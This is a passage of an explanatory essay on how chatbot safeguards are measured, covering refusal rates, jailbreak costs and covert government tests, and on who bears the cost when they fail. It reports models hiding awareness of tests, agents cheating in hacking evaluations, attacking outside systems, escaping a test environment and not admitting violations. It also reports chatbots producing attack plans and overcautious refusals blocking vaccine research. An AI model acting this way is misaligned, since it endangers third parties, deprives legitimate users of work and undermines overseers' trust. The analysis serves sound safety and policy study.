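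Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to detect whether it recognises tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic's later model Mythos behaved as if it had recognised tests, but its reasoning showed no trace of this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no mentions of testing in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring a model's output would miss awareness it never puts into words.

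Bayes' rule shows how much this could weaken the test as evidence. Suppose that fragile chatbots often recognise the skilled test and behave more cautiously, so that 40% of them withstand it instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 2, and a pass raises an estimate from 50% to only 67%, slightly less than the increase from 20 independent refusals.

The teacher's experiment may have the same problem. A bare question about making a bomb, from someone who has been planning lessons, looks rather like a test. An attacker with a plausible cover story might give the model fewer signs of a test, and the refusals she got would then be even weaker evidence that the model would refuse him.

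If a model knows it is being tested, that casts much less doubt on a failed test than on a refusal. If a tester obtains working instructions for an attack, the instructions are just as dangerous whether or not the model knew it was being tested. Even if the model complied because the request looked like an exercise, a real attacker could make his request look like one too.

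## How often displayed rules fail

A chatbot can refuse more than 99% of harmful requests and still give in to an attacker who keeps trying. Its developer could truthfully report a failure rate below 1% while a newspaper reported, also truthfully, that every persistent tester got through. To compare such claims, readers need to know whether each is based on the number of requests or the number of testers.

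### Four ways to count the same failures

A hypothetical company hires 50 people to test its chatbot. Each tester holds four conversations and makes ten harmful requests in each, so the chatbot receives 2,000 requests in 200 conversations. It gives ten harmful answers, spread over eight conversations and seven testers.

| What the company counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% |
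| Conversations | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Testers | 7 of 50 | 14% |

Six of the seven testers who succeeded were lucky, but the seventh found a bypass that works almost every time. If all 50 testers worked for two hours each, the bypass cost, meaning the paid work it took to find one reliable bypass, was 100 hours.

A developer can check whether a new version of its model is safer by sending the same requests to both versions and comparing the rates per request. But the rate per request is a poor measure of danger, because it depends so heavily on who wrote the requests. The rate per tester and the bypass cost are better measures of the danger from a determined attacker. The bypass cost applies mainly to the first attacker, however, because if he posts his method online, others may be able to use it at no cost until the developer fixes the weakness.

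### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.5% chance of succeeding and the attacker makes *n* = 200 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

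| Chance of success per attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the failure rate is cut to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot if each attempt takes the attacker an hour, but much less if a program makes the attempts.

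Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. An average of 0.5% might mean that the chatbot always answers one request in 200 and always refuses the other 199. Someone who picks one of those requests at random and repeats it 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of success. The formula also overstates the danger if the developer bans people who keep trying. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who loses his account after 20 attempts has about a 10% chance of success, unless he opens another account.

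On the other hand, an attacker can learn from each refusal, so his hundredth attempt may be much better than his first. He can also start with a method that worked for somebody else. The formula therefore probably gives too low a figure for a skilled attacker.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to get past a system's safeguards. They pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works for many malicious requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that they found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so a jailbroken chatbot may give a malicious user instructions that work.

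The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. On the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the second, experts had to develop a new bypass, which took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

These two real systems resemble Oak and Reed, the invented chatbots that refuse in the same words but differ in strength. Developers had trained both not to answer the requests in AISI's test, so either could easily have refused an ordinary user who asked plainly.

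Seven hours of work might deter someone acting on impulse, but an expert who has planned an attack for months can do it in a day. A comparison of two systems also doesn't establish a general trend. AISI found that even among very recent releases, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

The strength of a single system's safeguards also varies by subject. AISI's experts often found it much easier to get past a model's safeguards when the request did not concern biological misuse. One reason is that a developer may build a separate monitoring program for only one kind of danger. A chatbot that firmly refuses to discuss a virus may therefore be less firm about explosives.

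Buying the most capable model doesn't ensure strong safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate filters, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. An open-weight model may refuse the teacher's bomb question just as a commercial chatbot would, but her neighbour can run a modified version that refuses nothing.

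### What a bypass costs in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the cost of a bypass in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built software that combined known attack techniques and tried the combinations on four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, so that a lucky answer would not count as a reliable bypass.

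According to the accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), each model faced 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 guided by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
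| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Attacking the two strongest models is estimated to cost at least 245 times as much as attacking Grok 4.5 and at least 51 times as much as attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro. For attacks on cybersecurity safeguards alone, the cost for Grok was lower, at $24.

The table also shows how much expertise helps an attacker. On Grok, random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time and expert-guided attacks 77%. On Gemini, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. Using the random success rate in the formula for repeated attempts would badly underestimate a skilled attacker's chance of success.

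The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but they don't prove that the models have no universal jailbreaks. If 0.2% of all such attacks worked, and the attacks were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,500 attempts would all fail. The uncertainty is greater than this because attacks built from the same parts are not independent, and an attacker may use parts that FAR.AI did not include. FAR.AI therefore gives a minimum cost for these models and says that its result does not certify them as secure.

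These results are compatible with AISI's success against every system it tested. The two organisations tested different models, and FAR.AI mainly recombined documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts invented a new one when the known ones failed. A model could resist every technique in FAR.AI's collection and still be vulnerable to a new one invented by an expert.

The dollar figures are the cost of searching for a jailbreak with FAR.AI's software. An attacker without it would have to build his own or search by hand, which might cost more, while one who copied a working jailbreak from a friend would pay nothing. The ranking of the models therefore deserves more confidence than the individual prices, although a different set of attacks might change the ranking too.

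FAR.AI also points out that an attacker whom one chatbot refuses can try another, which the teacher overlooked when she tested only her own. If her chatbot is as well protected as Claude Fable 5, she has good reason to expect it to resist the attacks that FAR.AI tried. But that does not make her school much safer from someone who can spend $58 on finding a way past Grok's safeguards. The safety of third parties may depend most on the safeguards of the least protected capable chatbot that an attacker can reach.

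### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies that run them. Investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

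GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The information included methods and specific targets, and three of the four also suggested when to attack. GAO does not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

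The investigators saw refusals too. Both chatbots in the bomb scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information," according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One chatbot in the grid scenario refused to explain how to obtain materials but later did. If the investigators had stopped after a few refusals, as the teacher did, they might have been as reassured as she was.

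Safeguards that act after an answer did not prevent the failures either. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A late suspension may still stop someone from getting more help and could alert the company to a dangerous person, but it cannot take back instructions the person has already copied.

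GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, said in an interview that the experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO called the plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. One date did not match any scheduled event, and WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads on a map and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

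MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators used outside sources and their own experience, as well as the chatbots' answers, to assemble the plans. A less knowledgeable person might not have noticed the mistakes or known what to ask next. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12 hours should not be read as an estimate for a beginner.

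GAO tested each chatbot only once, which it accepts is too few tests for statistical significance. A chatbot that gave in to just one tester in 20 could still have failed its only test, so the result is weak evidence about any one chatbot. It is stronger evidence about the group, because all four failed. If each chatbot had a 47% chance of giving in to such a tester, all four would fail only about 5% of the time. It is therefore hard to believe that failures of this kind were rare among these chatbots in the spring of 2026. The chatbots faced different scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank them.

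GAO also tested older models than FAR.AI did. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude and ChatGPT models of the spring may therefore have been weaker than the versions FAR.AI attacked in July. The tasks differed too. GAO's investigators needed one usable plan and could adapt to each answer, while FAR.AI's software needed a single attack that would work on most of the requests in a domain.

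Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what a chatbot adds to information people can find elsewhere. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage over ordinary internet searches was outside the scope of its work. The objection matters for estimating how many extra attacks chatbots will cause, but it matters less for the teacher's trust. A chatbot that supplies a plan has broken the commitment she counted on, even if a search engine could have supplied the same plan.

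In an AISI study of a different task, people without expertise tried to write laboratory protocols for work with viruses. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. That finding doesn't transfer directly to bombs or substations, where the difficult steps are different, but it shows that chatbots can help even people who already have internet access.

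### What the companies counted

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it could not verify GAO's findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models.

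SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO had used paid accounts in the United States, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible use of limited resources, but it gives potential victims little reassurance, because an attacker in the United States can pay for an account.

OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT's answers and found three that fell short of its policies. It also sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. That model refused the requests that had led to those three answers and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI ran this test itself, and GAO did not check it. A developer can also more easily fix a model's responses to requests the developer has already seen than to ones attackers have yet to invent.

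If the three inadequate answers were among the 325 responses, OpenAI's failure rate per response was about 0.9%. At that rate, someone who made 325 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one inadequate answer. OpenAI's low failure rate is therefore compatible with GAO's finding that ChatGPT eventually gave an investigator information for an attack. OpenAI and GAO also disagree about which answers were harmful. OpenAI complained that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contribution to the plan from the investigators' own.

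Another count from the same tests makes the safeguards look even better. Walsh told FedScoop that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. This breakdown leaves no share for harmful answers, even though the investigators got what they were looking for. The harmful answers may have been too few to affect the rounded figures, or the company may have classed as benign some answers that GAO found useful.

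A low failure rate also means little unless we know how often the system refuses innocent requests. A chatbot that refused everything would have a bypass rate of zero and would be useless. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused more of GAO's requests, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show whether the newer model also refuses more innocent questions from chemistry students.

Even accurate safeguards can refuse mostly innocent people, because attackers are rare. Take 100,000 people who ask about explosives, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and again use invented numbers:

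| Safeguard | Attackers refused | Innocent people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: refuses 95% of attackers and 2% of others | 95 | 1,998 |
| Strict: refuses 99% of attackers and 10% of others | 99 | 9,990 |

Under the moderate safeguard, about 95% of refusals go to innocent people. The strict one stops four more attackers but turns away nearly 8,000 more innocent people. Whether that is worth it depends on what those four attackers could do with the answers and how much the innocent people lose by being refused.

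The trade-off varies by subject. AISI suggests that a kind of misuse may be easier to defend against if few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. A developer can block detailed questions about a rare pathogen without inconveniencing many people, but farmers, firefighters and film crews all ask about flammable materials. Someone who sees many refusals on such a subject may conclude that the safeguards are strong, when they may only be imprecise.

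### Failures that take little skill

The investigators at AISI and GAO were trying to get past safeguards, but safeguards can also fail when users make no attempt to bypass them. AISI's testers found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on subjects where the same models refused other requests. These gaps are worrying because they are open to people who would never learn how to bypass a safeguard. A published record of refusals would reveal them only if the testers had happened to include those requests.

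Copying someone else's jailbreak takes little skill. FAR.AI reports that some of its successful attacks used parts from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes. The difficulty of inventing a jailbreak therefore protects the public only until someone publishes it. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

A long conversation gives safeguards more chances to fail, even when the user isn't testing them. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 100 replies will contain at least one harmful reply about 10% of the time. If the safeguards also weaken during the conversation, so that the chance per reply rises steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1.9% at the last, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. A tester who sent only single requests would find a failure rate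 of 0.1% and miss this rise.

These numbers are invented, but many people have reason to care how AI behaves in long conversations. AISI found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening relies on its behaviour after hundreds of replies, which a test of first replies doesn't measure.

### Agents that exceed their limits

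An agent can break a rule while doing a legitimate task. AISI tested this by giving five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises in simulated environments with clear rules. All five sometimes ignored the rules without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. If each model had about the same number of runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of its training matter a great deal.

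Violations are counted per run, which is one attempt by an agent to complete a task. People who use agents may start many runs, so they can encounter a violation without looking for one. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one violation in ten runs would be 56% for Claude Mythos Preview and 78% for GPT-5.4. These figures apply to hacking exercises, where the task is to attack computer systems, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave while entering grades.

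Some violations were more serious than others. Searching the internet for a solution to an exercise makes the test result worthless but harms no one, while attacking computers outside the exercise could do damage. During one task, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI said the attempt might have worked if its defences had been weaker.

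The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A teacher who asked an agent whether it had followed her instructions would have the same problem.

Some agents have acted outside their test environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, which the institute had reported in August, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it to go beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the start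 of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring of runs, and reassessing how it designs the tests.

The agents acted against third parties, and even an expert institute that was looking for dangerous behaviour had not managed to protect them from it.

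## Who pays when the trust is misplaced

If the teacher's chatbot helps someone attack her school, the victims suffer the injuries and at first bear the medical bills and lost earnings themselves. Whether they can recover that money from somebody else depends on what they can prove, what the contracts allow and who has insurance.

Courts have decided very few such cases. The claims in a family's complaint and a developer's account of what the user did wrong are both allegations until a court has examined them.

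### Users who relied on a chatbot

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for severe epilepsy. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times.

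Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model is no longer available. City News Service reports that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine, from California, sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied this and blamed, at least in part, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. In November 2026, the article still listed the case among those against OpenAI.

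The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, filed a similar suit in October. They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and that OpenAI alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died, although it had the means to flag dangerous conversations. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want damages and limits on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the same lawyers filed two more suits for people who say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

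### People who never chose to trust it

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In her lawsuit, she claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack and that OpenAI's safeguards failed to detect the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. Lawyers in a case from Greenwich, Connecticut, argue that ChatGPT worsened the mental health crisis of a man who killed his mother and then himself.

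James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times reports. Gates could still win his civil case, which requires less proof than a criminal one, but he will probably have to prove what his wife did as well as what the chatbot contributed.

Victims can sue the attacker, but attackers are often dead, in prison or short of money, so the developer may be the only defendant able to pay.

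A victim also has to know that a chatbot was involved. Joshi's lawyers could cite the accused man's conversations, but most such conversations stay private. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, but did not report them to the authorities, which no law required it to do. If one of those users later poisoned somebody, the victim might never learn that there was a company to sue.

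Third parties can be companies too. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A company in that position has to pay to investigate the intrusion and repair the damage. In the United States it could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the intrusion caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. But the act requires intentional access without authorisation, and courts have rarely had to decide whether a developer intends what its agent does beyond its task. The company could also claim negligence, but many American courts reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

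### People who were wrongly refused

Safeguards also cause harm when they are too broad. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. The article gives no details of how long the block lasted or what work it delayed, so the extent of the harm is unknown. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an online discussion, an ordinary user described a similar problem. Claude answered questions about the virus itself, but its filter flagged the chat when the user asked about developing a vaccine.

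*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a fuller first-hand account by a scientist who was designing a Lassa fever vaccine after the Nigerian government called for one. The scientist had to compare the genes of virus strains that circulate in Nigeria and choose which parts the vaccine should target. The scientist reports that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek helped with the design. The scientist has not yet tested the result, so it is unclear how good that help was. Still, the episode shows that a refusal can delay an honest researcher without keeping the information from anyone willing to try another chatbot.

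Developers sometimes knowingly restrict legitimate users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and redirected to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate biologists, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that building better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges.

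Other models refuse ordinary research too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on routine biology tasks, and the models refused between 7% and 74% of them. They also refused between 1% and 62% of tasks written to imitate threats. If a model refuses routine tasks more often than imitation threats, its safeguard is poorly targeted. LatchBio sells software to biologists and would benefit from fewer refusals, so an independent group should repeat the test.

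Users who are wrongly refused have almost no legal remedy. They have usually agreed to terms that promise no particular answer, and a scientist can rarely prove that a vaccine would have arrived sooner with a chatbot's help. Some developers loosen restrictions for verified researchers, which helps people who are easy to verify. But in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user feared that this would leave out ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere. Patients who would have benefited from the research have even less chance of a remedy.

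### Businesses that build on the system

A business is usually responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after he had travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

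The sum was small, but the same reasoning could apply to a larger loss. Suppose a tutoring company builds its service on a developer's model, the model harms a pupil, and a court orders the company to pay $1 million. Business software contracts commonly cap the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the tutoring company's contract has this cap and it paid $60,000 in fees last year, it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer and must pay the other $940,000 itself.

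### What reaches the developer

Developers do pay for some failures. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that its design caused the alleged harm, and declined at that early stage to hold that the US Constitution's free-speech clause protected the chatbot's output.

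Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. A settlement does not establish whether a product was defective, and because these terms are secret, other developers learn little about what a failure costs. The lawsuits may also have changed the product. In late 2025, while they were pending, Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters.

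### Why a developer may not fix a known weakness

A developer that pays for only part of the harm its system causes may have no financial reason to prevent it. Suppose weak safeguards will cause $10 million of harm next year, and the developer can prevent all of it by spending $5 million. Lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer $2 million, and the victims would bear the other $8 million. The developer would therefore spend $3 million more on prevention than it would save.

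The developer saves $2 million by fixing the weakness but spends $5 million to do it, so it is $3 million better off doing nothing. Society would gain $5 million from the fix. With *s* for the developer's share of the harm, *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost of preventing it, a developer that cares only about money fixes the weakness when:

*s* × *H* > *C*

Here that means a share above 50%.

Suppose the developer could instead spend $500,000 on making its refusals of plain requests more consistent. This would prevent almost no harm, but it would reassure customers and bring in $1 million of extra profit. The developer would make this change and leave the real weakness unfixed. The experiments on refusals give no good evidence that customers respond this way, since people in them mostly disliked being refused. But business customers, schools and governments may value a chatbot that refuses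 reliably in a demonstration, even if individual users do not.

Wrongful refusals reduce what society gains from a safeguard. If the $5 million fix also stops honest users from doing work worth $3 million, society gains only $2 million, and if it stops work worth $6 million, society loses $1 million. The developer bears only part of that cost too, so it might make its safeguards too strict as easily as too weak. Refused customers can discourage strictness by complaining or leaving, while future victims do not know who they are and so cannot argue for it. Consistent with this, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models should not say no too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. A developer can also choose stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

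The Wan family's lawsuit may contain a real example of the incentive. Under OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family's lawyers argue that medication deserved the same hard limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The complaint states, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

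American copyright owners can sometimes claim up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss, so a developer has a strong reason to guard against copying. That does not prove money explains the difference between the two rules. Almost nobody needs a chatbot to recite a whole novel, but many people benefit from asking about their medicines, and a flat ban on those questions would hurt them.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

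AI companies try to leave losses with users through their terms of service. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. They also required business users to cover certain claims that outsiders might bring against OpenAI over how those users used the service (an indemnity).

These clauses protect developers less than they appear to when someone is physically hurt. Under the usual American rule, a seller cannot use a disclaimer to escape a product-liability claim for injuries caused by a new product. Minors can often cancel their contracts, which could matter in cases such as Raine and Habib. A cap on what the developer owes its users does not limit what it owes third parties, who never agreed to it. The clauses are most effective against businesses, which courts generally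 expect to protect their own interests.

Insurance spreads a loss over everyone who pays premiums. It can also encourage businesses to choose strong safeguards if insurers charge less for them, but insurers must be able to tell strong safeguards from weak ones. Many insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest of them to a general liability policy can decline to pay for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI.

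Suppose the tutoring company's policy contains this exclusion and the company has only $200,000. It goes bankrupt, and the injured pupil never receives most of the $1 million the court awarded. The exclusion was meant to protect the insurer, but the pupil, who had no part in the contract, bears much of the cost.

### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

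*B* < *P* × *L*

In the example, the fix costs $5 million and the expected harm is $10 million, so a developer that refused to make the fix would be negligent. If every victim sued and proved negligence, the developer would owe the full $10 million, and fixing the weakness would be cheaper. It pays for only 20% of the harm because many victims never discover the chatbot's role, cannot afford a lawyer, or accept a small settlement.

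Courts could compensate for the missing lawsuits by raising damages in successful cases. If one victim in five recovers, awarding each successful victim five times her loss would bring the developer's expected bill back to $10 million. American courts can do something like this through punitive damages. But in California, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, a victim seeking punitive damages has to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so ordinary carelessness about safeguards would not be enough.

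Product liability focuses more on the product than on the developer's conduct. Under California law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Once a victim has shown that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps victims, because the developer holds most of the test results.

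A strict rule that made developers pay for every failure would compensate more victims than a negligence rule, but it would not always produce more safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $12 million and would prevent $10 million of harm. The developer would not add it under either rule, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The strict rule would shift the $10 million loss from the victims to the developer.

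### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

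Several of its rules address the obstacles that keep a developer's share of the harm low:

- Companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.
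- A company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

The last rule could help someone hurt by an attacker who got instructions from a chatbot. She would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She would also have to show that the defect contributed to her injury.

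The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help the tutoring company or Hugging Face. It also does not compensate a scientist whom a chatbot wrongly refused.

It is also unclear how the directive applies to chatbots, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is like the newspaper's advice. The victim would reply that the developer designed software to generate answers and block dangerous ones, and that this software malfunctioned. Courts have not yet settled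 the question, but the victim has the better argument where a safeguard failed, because a newspaper does not claim to decide for each reader whether they may see an article.

### Safety statements that mislead the public

Consumer-protection law addresses misplaced trust more directly, because it concerns what companies lead people to believe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC can act before anyone is injured.

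The FTC used this approach against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, under an order that the FTC finalised in 2025. A developer that advertised safeguards it had never properly tested could face a similar complaint.

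Whether a safety statement is false can depend on its wording. "Our chatbot will not help anyone plan an attack" is false if testers keep getting plans from it, but "We train our chatbot to refuse requests for help with attacks" can be true even if the training works very poorly. To challenge the second statement, a regulator would have to argue that it misleads by omission because the developer knows how often the training fails and does not disclose it. That argument resembles Baier's test, since the developer would be profiting from trust that customers would lose if they knew what it knew.

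State governments can also sue, and Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. But consumer-protection law typically provides refunds, penalties and orders to change behaviour, which offer little to the third party, who bought nothing and may never have seen the advertisement.

### How developers defend themselves

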